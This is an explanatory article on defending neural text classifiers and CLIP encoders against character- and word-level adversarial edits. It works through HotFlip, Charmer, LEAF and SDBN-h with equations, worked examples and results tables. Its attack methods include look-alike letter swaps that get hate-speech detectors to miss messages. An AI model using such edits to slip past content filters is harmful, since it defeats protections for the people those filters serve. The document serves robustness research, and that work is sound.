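# Adversarial training and contrastive regularisation as defences for neural models on discrete inputs

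## Why adversarial training is hard on discrete inputs

Adversarial training and contrastive regularisation train a neural classifier so that small, deliberate changes to its input do not make it misclassify that input. The problem became well known through image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that GoogLeNet classified correctly and shifted its pixels by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. The network then gave a different answer, although the picture looked the same to a person. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong.

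Text classifiers have the same weakness. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which a hate-speech detector misses a message after someone replaces a few letters with Cyrillic or Cherokee look-alikes, or leaves letters out. People trying to evade spam filters and network intrusion detectors also have a direct interest in finding such changes. These systems take discrete inputs, which consist of symbols, categories or whole numbers with no valid values in between. Adversarial training, the standard defence, was developed on images and depends on being able to change an input by a very small amount.

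### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters so that its average loss, a number measuring how wrong its answers are, becomes small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst permitted version of each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

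θ stands for the parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the input. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, it is often a box in which no pixel may change by more than ε. The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model on whatever the attack found. Every update changes the model, so the attack has to run again for the next batch.

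If the formula's inner maximum is small, the loss is small for every permitted change, so none of them fools the model. This guarantee holds only for the true maximum, and a practical attack finds a point that may not be close to it.

On images the attack follows the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and returns to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it:

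$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change it by at most 8, in steps of 2. If the loss rises with that pixel's brightness, one step takes it to 102. The same step lowers a neighbouring pixel by 2 if the loss falls as that pixel gets brighter, and it moves all the other pixels too. After four steps in the same direction, the first pixel is at 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection Π returns it to 108. Every step produces an image that a screen can display.

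Random changes of the same size are a poor substitute for adversarial ones. In Goodfellow and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiments, a network without adversarial training got 89.4% of FGSM examples wrong, and training on FGSM examples cut that to 17.9%. Two forms of training on random noise left the error at 86.2% and 90.4%. In an input with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so most noise hardly raises the loss and the model learns little from it.

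Even on images, nobody can compute the true maximum of the loss, because it has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found peaks of very similar height, so they conjectured that attacks using gradients alone would not do much better than PGD. In 2017 their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their best for small colour photographs kept 46%. This is decent evidence that the inner problem can be solved in practice for images.

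### A gradient step on a letter

A character-level classifier usually receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the character's place in the alphabet. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) uses an alphabet of 70 symbols: 26 letters, ten digits, 33 other characters and the newline. The letter "a" might then be a 1 followed by 69 zeros.

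The loss has a gradient with respect to those 70 numbers, but the attacker's step produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any character. With α at 0.1, the entry for "a" moves from 1 to 0.9 or 1.1, and the other entries become 0.1 or −0.1. The result can't be written as text.

Rounding to the nearest character after a small step gives back "a", because the entry for "a" is still the largest. An attack that rounds after each small step therefore returns the original text, however long it runs. A different letter can replace "a" only once α exceeds 0.5, which is equivalent to moving an image pixel by half the brightness scale. At that size, the gradient is no longer a reliable guide to the loss. The sign rule also gives every symbol with a positive gradient the same entry, so it cannot choose among them.

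Images are technically discrete too, since an ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels. But neighbouring levels look almost identical, so a classifier has no good reason to treat brightness 100 and 101 differently. Letters have no comparable order or spacing, so "b" is no nearer to "a" than "z" is.

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, identifies two problems with discrete inputs. There is no obvious way to measure the distance between them, and an attacker cannot minimise that distance by computing gradients with respect to the input. For characters, edit distance is a reasonably good measure, but it does not provide the missing gradient. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another, so "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Hallo" and 2 from "Haloo".

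Models may also fail on text for a different reason than on images. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed image attacks to the way tiny changes to many thousands of pixels, all pushing the output in the same direction, add up to a large change. An attacker who alters two letters in a news item can't accumulate small changes like this. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) proposes another cause for text. With a large vocabulary and limited data, some words will by chance appear more often in one class than in the other. The model learns to rely on these words, and an attacker can swap them in. This explanation fits words better than single characters, because each symbol in a 70-symbol alphabet occurs so often that chance imbalances mostly average out.

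### Counting the possible edits

Without a usable step, the attacker has to search. In a text of 200 characters over the 70-symbol alphabet, each position can take any of 69 other symbols, which gives 13,800 single substitutions. For two substitutions, there are 19,900 pairs of positions and 69 × 69 = 4,761 ways to fill each pair, or about 94.7 million texts. Three substitutions give about 431 billion. For one training example, a machine that classifies 10,000 texts a second would need under two seconds to test all the single substitutions, about 2.6 hours for the doubles and well over a year for the triples.

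Insertions and deletions add to this, since a text of 200 characters has 200 characters to delete and 201 gaps where any of 70 symbols can be inserted. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, treat all three kinds of edit at once by placing an empty slot before, between and after the characters. Filling an empty slot is an insertion, and emptying a full one is a deletion. The text then has 401 slots, each with 71 possible contents, so at most 28,471 strings lie within one edit of it. The true number is slightly lower because different edits can give the same string, as when either "l" is deleted from "Hello". The count grows exponentially with the number of edits, and the paper cites a proof that finding the best attack on text is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, which means that nobody knows an efficient method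 for all cases.

Changes of length also break the formula. The expression x + δ requires the altered input to have the same shape as the original, so no δ can turn a list of 200 vectors into a list of 201. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes the same obstacle in verification, the attempt to prove that no permitted edit changes a model's answer. A common technique for images encloses all permitted inputs in a box and bounds the network's output over the whole box. It needs inputs of fixed length, which rules out insertions and deletions. It fails even with substitutions alone, because any character may change at any position. A box around all the single substitutions therefore also contains every other string of the same length, and no useful classifier gives the same answer to all of those. An earlier method avoids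 this problem by checking the edits one at a time, which can take tens of thousands of passes through the network for one text.

Validity rules also constrain features of network traffic, such as packet counts and protocol codes. A record with bytes sent but no packets describes impossible traffic, so an attack must keep features consistent with one another as well as give each a permitted value.

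### Two ways round the obstacle

The first layer of a text model turns each symbol into an embedding, a vector of real numbers, and the computation is continuous from there on. An attacker inside the training loop can therefore leave the text alone and perturb the embeddings. Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(v(x)+\delta), y)$$

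where v(x) is the sequence of embeddings for the text x, and the limit on δ keeps its total size below ε. This is embedding-space adversarial training. Gradient steps work on it just as they do on an image.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) extended this method to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. Because the perturbed vectors match no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer, they proposed it only as a regulariser to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not as a defence. A variant that can also learn from unlabelled reviews reduced error on a standard set of film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. They normalised the embeddings because a network can otherwise make any bounded perturbation negligible by learning very large vectors.

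Researchers disagree about whether embedding-space training also protects against real edits. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier sets of experiments in which it gave little protection, but their own experiments showed clear gains for BERT, an older pretrained language model, under attacks that change characters or words. They attribute part of the difference to computing time. PGD with T steps needs T + 1 backward passes through the network for each example in each epoch (one full run through the training data), and one epoch on 25,000 film reviews took about two hours on a single graphics card. They found that perturbations from one step and from many steps pointed the same way in over 90% of dimensions, so they took one step and used the time saved to train for more epochs.

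Those gains were measured against particular attacks, and the training objective does not guarantee them. A small ball around an embedding contains no other symbol's embedding. A region wide enough to include every alternative symbol at every position contains all strings of that length, which is the box problem again. For sizes in between, the loss can be low inside the region but high on a real misspelling just outside it.

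Discrete adversarial training avoids unreachable vectors by training on real altered inputs. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} L(f_\theta(a(x)), y)$$

where a(x) is the text that some chosen attack produces from x. The maximum has disappeared from the formula, and with it the guarantee, since a(x) is only the worst text that this attack managed to find.

Finding the text that raises the loss most takes too long to do during training. AG News, a common benchmark of short news items, has 120,000 training texts. At 200 characters each, trying every single-character substitution on every text would take about 1.66 billion forward passes per epoch, where ordinary training needs 120,000. Practical methods therefore approximate the search. Gradient-guided character flips use one backward pass to estimate which substitution raises the loss most. *Consistency Training with Virtual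 Adversarial Discrete Perturbation* (2021) describes a similar method for whole tokens (words or pieces of words), which keeps a short list of candidates for a position and picks the one whose displacement from the original aligns best with the gradient. These methods use the gradient only to rank real candidates, so the result is always valid text. But the ranking is a linear estimate of the effect of a large change, and that estimate can be wrong.

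Greedy search fixes the best single edit before looking for the next. This avoids testing the 94.7 million pairs, but can miss two edits that are damaging only together. Word-level attacks require further computation because they must preserve meaning, and *TAVAT* (2020) points out that trial and error becomes computationally demanding once a language model has to vet the candidates. Many defences save computation by using a fixed list of synonyms, but Yang and colleagues note that robustness drops sharply when the attacker's list differs from the defender's.

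Rounding can work if the step size is not limited. In *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) converted images into sequences of entries from a learned codebook, a kind of visual vocabulary. They took one gradient step on the pixels with no limit on its size, ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient, and encoded the result again. The step was large enough to change the codebook entries. Training a ResNet50 image classifier this way raised its accuracy from 12.19% to 30.66% under FGSM, and from 76.13% to 76.52% on unaltered images.

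Mao and colleagues sought an advantage that earlier researchers had found in text. Adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images, but it can improve accuracy on ordinary text. They suggest that training on typing errors helps because people really make them, whereas computed pixel noise never occurs in natural images. Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on clean images, however. It lowered the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier on them from 0.94% to 0.84%.

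### Contrastive regularisation

Contrastive regularisation leaves the input unchanged and shapes the model's internal representations instead. It adds a term to the loss that pulls the representations of matching inputs together and pushes the others apart. Each example, called the anchor, needs one positive, which is an input that should match it, such as another text of the same class, and some negatives, which should not match it. Related methods include centre losses, which pull representations towards a class average, and margin losses, which enforce a minimum gap between classes.

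The most widely used contrastive term is InfoNCE, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), where the task was to pick out the true continuation of a sequence from a set of random samples. The original formula allows any positive score for how well two items match. A common choice is the exponential of their similarity divided by a constant τ, the temperature:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j^-/\tau}}$$

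Here s⁺ is the anchor's similarity to the positive, and each s⁻ is its similarity to a negative. Similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1. The fraction is the probability the model would assign to the positive if the task were to pick the anchor's partner from the whole group, so the loss is an ordinary classification loss for that task.

At a temperature of 0.1, two negatives with similarities 0.2 and 0.1 have scores of e² ≈ 7.4 and e¹ ≈ 2.7, about 10.1 together. If the positive has similarity 0.9, its score is e⁹ ≈ 8,103, its share of all three scores is 99.9%, and the loss is about 0.001. If the positive has similarity 0.3, its score is e³ ≈ 20.1, its share is about 67%, and the loss is about 0.41. The slope of the loss matters even more for training, and a small increase in the positive's similarity lowers the loss about 270 times as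 fast in the second case as in the first. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model still confuses and leaves well-separated pairs almost unchanged.

This calculation doesn't require an attack. The positives and negatives come from labels or from a second version of the same text, and the model computes their representations anyway. A batch of 64 examples adds only 2,016 pairwise similarities, which take trivial computation compared with a single pass through a large network, let alone 13,800 passes. Discrete inputs aren't a problem either, because the gradient runs from the similarities to the model's parameters, without any change to the text. Some methods use attacked copies as positives, and those still require a search for attacks.

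The contrastive term takes little computation because it depends only on the representations of the texts in the batch, and for the same reason it guarantees no robustness. Unlike the min-max objective, which takes a maximum over altered inputs, InfoNCE includes no altered inputs. Two models can represent every training text identically, and so have the same contrastive loss, yet treat the 13,800 neighbours of each text completely differently.

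Certification work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues gives a way to estimate how many edits a model can withstand. The model's margin is the lead of the correct class's score over its nearest rival. If one edit can shift this margin by at most G, the answer is safe for about margin divided by G edits. With a margin of 7 and a G of 2, three edits cannot change the answer. Pushing classes apart should raise the margin, but the contrastive term places no limit on G. If training doubled the margin to 14 but also raised G to 8, the guarantee would shrink from three edits to one. Contrastive training may lower G in practice, because a model that treats two differently worded texts alike may well be less sensitive to wording in general, but only experiments with attacks can show whether it does.

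The benefits of contrastive learning do not seem to come from accurate estimates of mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Minimising the InfoNCE loss raises a lower bound on mutual information, which could make representations more informative and perhaps more robust. But Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. They built a corrected version that estimates it much better, but the correction did not improve performance on later tasks.

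### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 test inputs right and an attack then breaks 630 of those 900, clean accuracy is 90%, attack success rate is 70% and robust accuracy is 27%. A defence can lower the attack success rate and still reduce robust accuracy if it also lowers clean accuracy enough.

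Chai and colleagues call robust accuracy "after-attack accuracy", and count inputs the model misclassified before the attack as errors. In one study they cite, a character-level attack cut a hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%, which implies an attack success rate of about 86%.

All these figures depend on the attack as well as the model. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, since a stronger attack might break more inputs, while certification gives a lower bound. The limits on the attack matter as much as its strength, so robust accuracy against an attack allowed one edit is not comparable with robust accuracy against one allowed to change ten per cent of the characters.

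Gradient masking can make a model's measured robustness misleadingly high, because the model's gradients mislead the attack although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Training against FGSM can produce it. FGSM takes a single step along the local slope, and the network can learn a loss surface that bends sharply around the training points, so that the step lands somewhere harmless. One sign of masking is that an attack with less information does better. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that FGSM-trained networks held up better against white-box attacks, which can read the model's gradients, than against black-box attacks, which cannot. A small random move before the gradient step was enough to get past the defence.

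The general remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it is testing. Typo-correctors, which clean up the words of a text before the classifier reads it, show how much the choice of attack can matter. Their inventors tested them against attackers who followed strict rules, such as leaving the first and last letter of each word alone and using only lowercase English letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked a related defence, which maps similar-looking words to one shared code. Their attack succeeded on 0.96% of inputs under the full set of rules, 98.09% when only the lowercase rule was lifted, and 100% with no rules at all. They achieved the 98.09% rate without redesigning the search to suit the defence, by dropping one assumption on which the defence depended.

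Discrete inputs have a small advantage for evaluation. An attack that tries real edits and measures the resulting loss uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. For a single substitution in a 200-character text, an evaluator can test all 13,800 candidates and find the exact worst case, which is impossible for an image. With two substitutions there are 94.7 million candidates, too many to test, so the evaluator has to rely on searches that may miss the worst case.

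## Training on character edits: HotFlip and its successors

A small gradient step cannot turn one letter into another, but the gradient can be used to compare possible replacements. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a character attack based on this idea that is fast enough to run during training. Researchers have since used the attack against other character-level models, including domain-name classifiers.

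### Scoring a flip

A flip replaces one character with another. Replacing character *a* with *b* at position *i* lowers one entry of the one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The change is therefore a vector with −1 in the place for *a*, +1 in the place for *b*, and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying it by the gradient gives a first-order estimate of the rise in the loss:

$$\text{score}(a \to b \text{ at } i) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

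One forward and one backward pass give every gradient the formula needs, so the attacker can score all 13,800 single-character substitutions in a 200-character text by subtracting one gradient value from another.

One of the study's examples is a news item about the township of Soweto marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier gave the correct class, World, a probability of 57%. After a single flip turned "mood" into "mooP", it gave Science/Technology 95%. The invented gradients below show how an attacker could find that flip.

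| Flip | Gradient for the new character | Gradient for the old character | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mood → food | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| mood → mord | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| mood → mooP | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.9 |

Changing "mood" to "Food" has the highest score, but Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a change only if the resulting word was not in the vocabulary, because a real word could alter the meaning. The "r" in "mord" has the largest gradient of any new character, but it scores poorly because the "o" it replaces was already raising the loss almost as much. The best remaining change is therefore "mooP".

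When the model gives World a probability of 57%, the loss is −ln 0.57, or about 0.56. Adding the score of 0.9 gives an estimated loss of 1.46, which corresponds to a probability of 23%. In the experiment, the model gave World at most 5% after the flip, a loss of at least 3.0. An attacker can tolerate errors of this size as long as the ranking of the flips is roughly right.

### Insertions, deletions and longer attacks

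The classifier in the study stores each word in a fixed number of slots and fills the unused ones with padding. Inserting a letter shifts the rest of the word one slot to the right, so the attack can treat an insertion as a series of flips. Turning "cat" into "chat" changes the second slot from "a" to "h", the third from "t" to "a", and the fourth from padding to "t". Deleting a letter shifts the rest of the word one slot to the left, so the attack can treat a deletion as a series of flips too.

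Adding up the scores of the flips in a chain would favour long chains, since each extra flip makes the total change larger. The attack therefore divides the sum by the length of the change vector, which is √(2N) for N flips. The divisor is √2 for a single flip and √6 for the insertion in "cat", so the insertion needs a raw score about 1.7 times as high as a flip's to be chosen. An insertion at the start of a nine-letter word takes ten flips and needs a raw score about 3.2 times as high. This may partly explain why the attack used flips about 80% of the time. Among the other edits, it used deletions twice as often as insertions.

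HotFlip uses a beam search for attacks with several edits. At each step, it computes a new gradient for each of the *b* best partly edited texts, extends each text by one edit and keeps the best *b* results. A sequence's score is the sum of its edits' scores. Each edit's score comes from the gradient at the text just before that edit, so the search can adjust to the effect of earlier edits, although every score is still an estimate.

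A search of *r* steps with beam width *b* takes on the order of *br* forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the exact loss of every candidate would take on the order of *brL|V|* forward passes, where *L* is the length of the text and *|V|* the size of the alphabet. For 20 edits to a 200-character text over 70 symbols, with a beam of 10, the search takes about 200 passes in each direction, while measuring exact losses would take about 2.8 million forward passes. On a machine that classifies 10,000 texts a second, the exact measurement would take nearly five minutes per text.

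### Results on news items

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a CharCNN-LSTM, a network that builds word representations from characters and then reads the words in order. They used AG News, whose test set has 7,600 items in four classes. With a beam size of 10 and a limit of 10% of the characters, the attack needed to change 4.18% on average. The changes hardly affected crowd workers, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on clean items and 85.71% on altered ones.

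Running the full beam search on every training example would have been too slow, so the training attack computed one gradient and applied the highest-scoring flips all at once, changing 20% of the characters. It left out insertions and deletions, which take many times longer to generate, and the robustness test left them out too.

The study compared this defence with two others. One added adversarial noise to the character embeddings, following Miyato and colleagues. The other trained on edits from a black-box attack, which tries random character changes without access to the gradients. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming the success rate counts only items the model classified correctly before the attack.

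| Training | Clean error | Attack success rate | Implied robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
| Embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% | 11.6% |
| Black-box edits | 8.60% | 95.63% | 4.0% |
| HotFlip edits | 7.65% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

Of the two defences that used real edits, black-box edits lowered the attack success rate by only 2.5 points, while HotFlip edits lowered it by almost 29. So real text was not enough unless the edits also hurt the model. Embedding noise, which uses the gradient but produces no real text, had an effect between the two.

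However, HotFlip training had an advantage in this comparison because the test attack scored flips by the same formula as the training attack, so gradient masking may account for part of its lead. The improvement in clean error is also small, about 47 of the 7,600 test items, and another training run might have given a somewhat different figure.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining 69% mainly to the gap between the two attacks. The training attack picks all its flips from one gradient, so it cannot account for how they interact. Two flips in the same word may each score highly, even though the second adds little once the first has made the word unrecognisable. The beam search recomputes the gradient after each flip and finds combinations that did not appear in training. Allowing the training attack twice as many flips did not make up for choosing them less well. Researchers had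 already seen this with images, where the strongest attacks are too slow for training and can break models trained on weaker ones. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it directly by training a model on beam-search examples.

Character-level models may also be unusually fragile. They compute a separate representation for any string, however garbled, whereas a word-level model maps every unknown word to the same placeholder. In the CharCNN-LSTM, changing one letter often moved a word close to unrelated words. For example, the nearest neighbours of "loral", an altered "local", were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the closest five.

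HotFlip can also swap whole words, but this is much harder without changing the meaning. The researchers required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and excluded very common words. Under these rules, one or two swaps made a sentiment classifier misclassify only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

### Real edits and embedding noise in pretrained models

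BERT and later language models learn from huge amounts of text before they are trained for a particular task, so defences might rank differently for them. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of adversarial training on a small BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They used two datasets, MR (short texts) and IMDB (long texts).

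Three of their defences trained the model on real word swaps and two on perturbed embeddings. Of the two embedding methods, PGD-AT trained the model to give the right label on the perturbed embeddings, while LDS penalised any difference between the model's predictions with and without the perturbation. For comparison, they also trained on back-translated reviews, which a program had translated into another language and back. The program made these paraphrases once, before training, without attacking the model. The success rates below are averages over four word-swap attacks.

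| Training | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Clean accuracy, MR | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Minutes to train, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.8% | 85.27% | 93.49% | 79 |
| Word swaps (three methods) | 56.1–57.2% | 49.2–59.5% | 83.58–84.61% | 92.59–92.70% | 1,494–1,601 |
| Embedding noise (two methods) | 60.5–61.5% | 66.2–71.4% | 86.49–86.59% | 93.24–93.80% | 158–163 |
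| Back-translation | 56.5% | 41.6% | 84.96% | 93.44% | 211 |

On average, real edits give more protection than embedding noise, as in the HotFlip study. The gains are much smaller, though, and on IMDB embedding noise left the model more vulnerable than ordinary training did. Yang and colleagues, however, trained for more epochs and found clear gains for BERT, so the result depends partly on how well the embedding method is tuned. Altinisik and colleagues used three gradient steps within a radius of 0.003.

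One attack, A2T, was an exception to the averages. It uses gradients to choose which word to replace, then picks a close synonym. On MR it succeeded on 20.9% of inputs against PGD-AT, compared with 26.5–30.8% against the three models trained on word swaps and 33.8% against the undefended model. TextFooler, which chooses words without gradients by deleting each one and measuring the effect, succeeded more often against PGD-AT (87.8%) than against the undefended model (82.1%).

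Gradient masking could explain this pattern, since PGD-AT helped against A2T, which uses gradients, but hurt against the attack that does not. Another possible explanation is that A2T is limited to close synonyms, whose embeddings are more likely to lie near the region used in training. The experiments do not distinguish between the two.

Training on word swaps lowered clean accuracy on both datasets, the reverse of the HotFlip result, and the loss was larger on unfamiliar data. Models trained on MR and tested on Yelp business reviews scored 80.41–83.62% after word-swap training, 87.06% after ordinary training and 88.16% after PGD-AT. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that a fast search for replacement words sometimes changes a review's meaning but not its label, so the model learns from wrong labels. This should be less of a problem with character edits, since crowd workers in the HotFlip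 study could still classify the altered news items.

Robustness to word swaps does not necessarily carry over to character edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that an existing defence that trains on word-level attacks raised the success rate of their character-level attack, Charmer, by 3.32 points compared with ordinary training. A model that has to withstand character edits probably needs to be trained on them.

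### Character edits for CLIP

HotFlip does not transfer directly to models that use a tokenizer, because their inputs are tokens rather than one-hot characters, and changing one letter can change how the text is divided into tokens. The Charmer attack uses no gradients. It tries a space at every position, including the gaps between characters, and keeps the positions where the loss is highest. It then tries every symbol of the alphabet at those positions, makes the most damaging edit and repeats the process until the model gives a wrong answer. Against a BERT model trained on AG News, it succeeded on 98.51% of inputs, with an average of 3.68 edits.

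With 20 positions, a 200-character text and 70 symbols, each of those edits takes about 1,800 forward passes. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) developed an attack for training that needs less computation, and used it on CLIP. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder place pictures and captions in a shared space, where matching pairs lie close together. Image search systems and text-to-image generators use the text encoder, so an attack on it can affect all of them.

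Their method, LEAF, picks ρ positions at random, tries a space in each and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then tries ρ random characters there and keeps the one with the highest loss. With ρ at 50, this takes 100 forward passes per text, whatever its length. Because every text needs the same number of passes, LEAF can attack a batch of 128 captions on a graphics card in two rounds of 6,400 texts each. With ρ at 1, the attack is a random edit.

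The training objective needs no labels:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{S_i'} \left\| f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i) - f_\theta(S_i') \right\|_2^2$$

Here S is a caption, S′ is any permitted text within *k* edits of it, f_CLIP is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and f_θ is the encoder being trained. Training moves the new encoder's representation of the altered caption towards the original encoder's representation of the unaltered one. Like contrastive regularisation, this brings matching inputs together, but it does not need negatives, because the fixed encoder already keeps different captions apart. The new encoder can replace the old one in an image generator without retraining the generator.

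To measure the speed of the attack, the researchers trained a smaller CLIP model for one epoch with each method and tested it on AG News against Charmer, limited to one edit. The model had no training in classifying news, so it compared each news item with one picture per class and chose the closest.

| Training attack | Seconds per batch of 128 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
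| Charmer, 20 positions | 118.19 | 76.70% | 60.17% |
| Charmer, 1 position | 15.17 | 76.37% | 60.20% |
| LEAF, ρ = 50 | 3.23 | 76.63% | 59.80% |
| LEAF, ρ = 20 | 1.83 | 76.87% | 58.30% |

LEAF with ρ at 50 was about 37 times as fast as the full version of Charmer and lost less than half a point of robust accuracy. A weaker training attack therefore reduced robustness very little here, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues blamed theirs for most of the remaining failures. However, LEAF's test was easier because it allowed only one edit, so there were no interactions between edits for the training attack to miss.

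The main experiments trained larger models for 30 epochs on 80,000 captions, and the text encoders needed only one graphics card. For ViT-L/14, which already had a robust image encoder, LEAF raised robust accuracy on AG News from 44.5% to 63.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.0%. Training on random edits alone gave 54.4% robust accuracy, so slightly more than half of the gain did not require searching for damaging edits.

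LEAF trained on single edits, but its model was more accurate than the original under attack for every number of edits up to five. The original's accuracy was almost zero at four or more. Robustness remained much weaker in sentiment classification. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, LEAF raised robust accuracy against one edit from 6.8% to 23.2%. Clean accuracy was near 72%, so a single character edit could still overturn about two-thirds of the correct answers.

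LEAF forbids edits that create a new English word, a rule much like HotFlip's ban on real words. Without this rule, robust accuracy on AG News rose further, to 66.3%, but accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. With the rule, it fell only to 72.6%. A likely reason is that CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the class names. If training forces "beer" and "bear" to have the same representation, the encoder can no longer distinguish them.

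The same rule matters when testing image generators. One unrestricted attack changed "stop sign" to "shop sign", and the generator correctly drew a shop sign. With the rule in place, two edits could still make the standard Stable Diffusion 1.5 generator produce a picture very different from the one requested. For example, it drew a picture with a footballer from an altered request for a grizzly bear. Pictures made with the LEAF encoder stayed closer to the original captions.

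In image search using captions attacked with two character edits, the robust ViT-L/14 model ranked the correct picture first 40.22% of the time, compared with 30.66% for the original model. On unaltered captions, the robust model scored only 0.4 points lower. For the larger ViT-g/14 model, robust training raised accuracy under attack by about 11 points but lowered it on unaltered captions by almost 5. The researchers trained the text and image encoders separately and did not test an attack that alters a caption and a picture together.

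### Edits that break tokens

LEAF still needs a hundred forward passes for each edit. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, choose a character edit from a single gradient, as HotFlip does, but for models that take tokens as input. They work with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adapts a large model by training only a small number of parameters. A common form, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

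Their basic method, SDBN, is embedding-space adversarial training with one FGSM step of 0.0001 in each dimension. It works well as a regulariser when data are scarce. With 10% of the training data for Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions, it raised the clean accuracy of BERT with LoRA from 66.42% to 72.86%. With all the data, the gain was only 0.21 points. Altinisik and colleagues also found that embedding noise can improve accuracy on ordinary text.

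Many spelling errors, however, produce representations outside the region on which the method trains. "Card" is a single token, but without its "a" it becomes two, "c" and "rd". A misspelt "reactivate" splits into "react", "via" and "te". The model receives pieces that rarely appeared together in training, and every later token moves to a new position. Cohen and colleagues plotted the resulting representations and found that many lay far outside the region that the embedding noise covers, while changes to whole words mostly stayed inside it.

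Their variant SDBN-h adds real misspellings. For each training text it picks one type of edit at random, such as deleting a character, swapping two neighbours or inserting a Cyrillic look-alike, and generates every version of the text with one such edit. It then selects

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z \in C(x)} \langle g, E(z) - E(x) \rangle$$

where C(x) is the set of edited texts, E gives a text's embeddings and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the original embeddings. The model trains on the chosen text z\*. This is HotFlip's score with embeddings in place of one-hot vectors, since both multiply the gradient by the displacement that a real edit causes. Part of each batch gets these edits, and the rest gets ordinary embedding noise.

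SDBN-h's ranking may be least accurate for edits that cause large displacements, which are the edits that motivated the method. The published algorithm also has no rule against creating other words, so it could turn "card" into "car" and keep the old label.

Cohen and colleagues tested SDBN-h on BLESS, a task in which the model identifies how two words are related. They trained DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, with LoRA on 1,000 clean examples. The comparisons included NEFTune, which adds random noise to the embeddings.

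| Training | Clean | Deleted character | Swapped characters | Doubled character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.81% | 60.67% | 56.82% | 68.51% |
| NEFTune | 89.08% | 61.19% | 57.22% | 69.42% |
| SDBN | 89.83% | 60.84% | 57.22% | 68.66% |
| SDBN-h | 89.61% | 65.14% | 62.80% | 72.54% |

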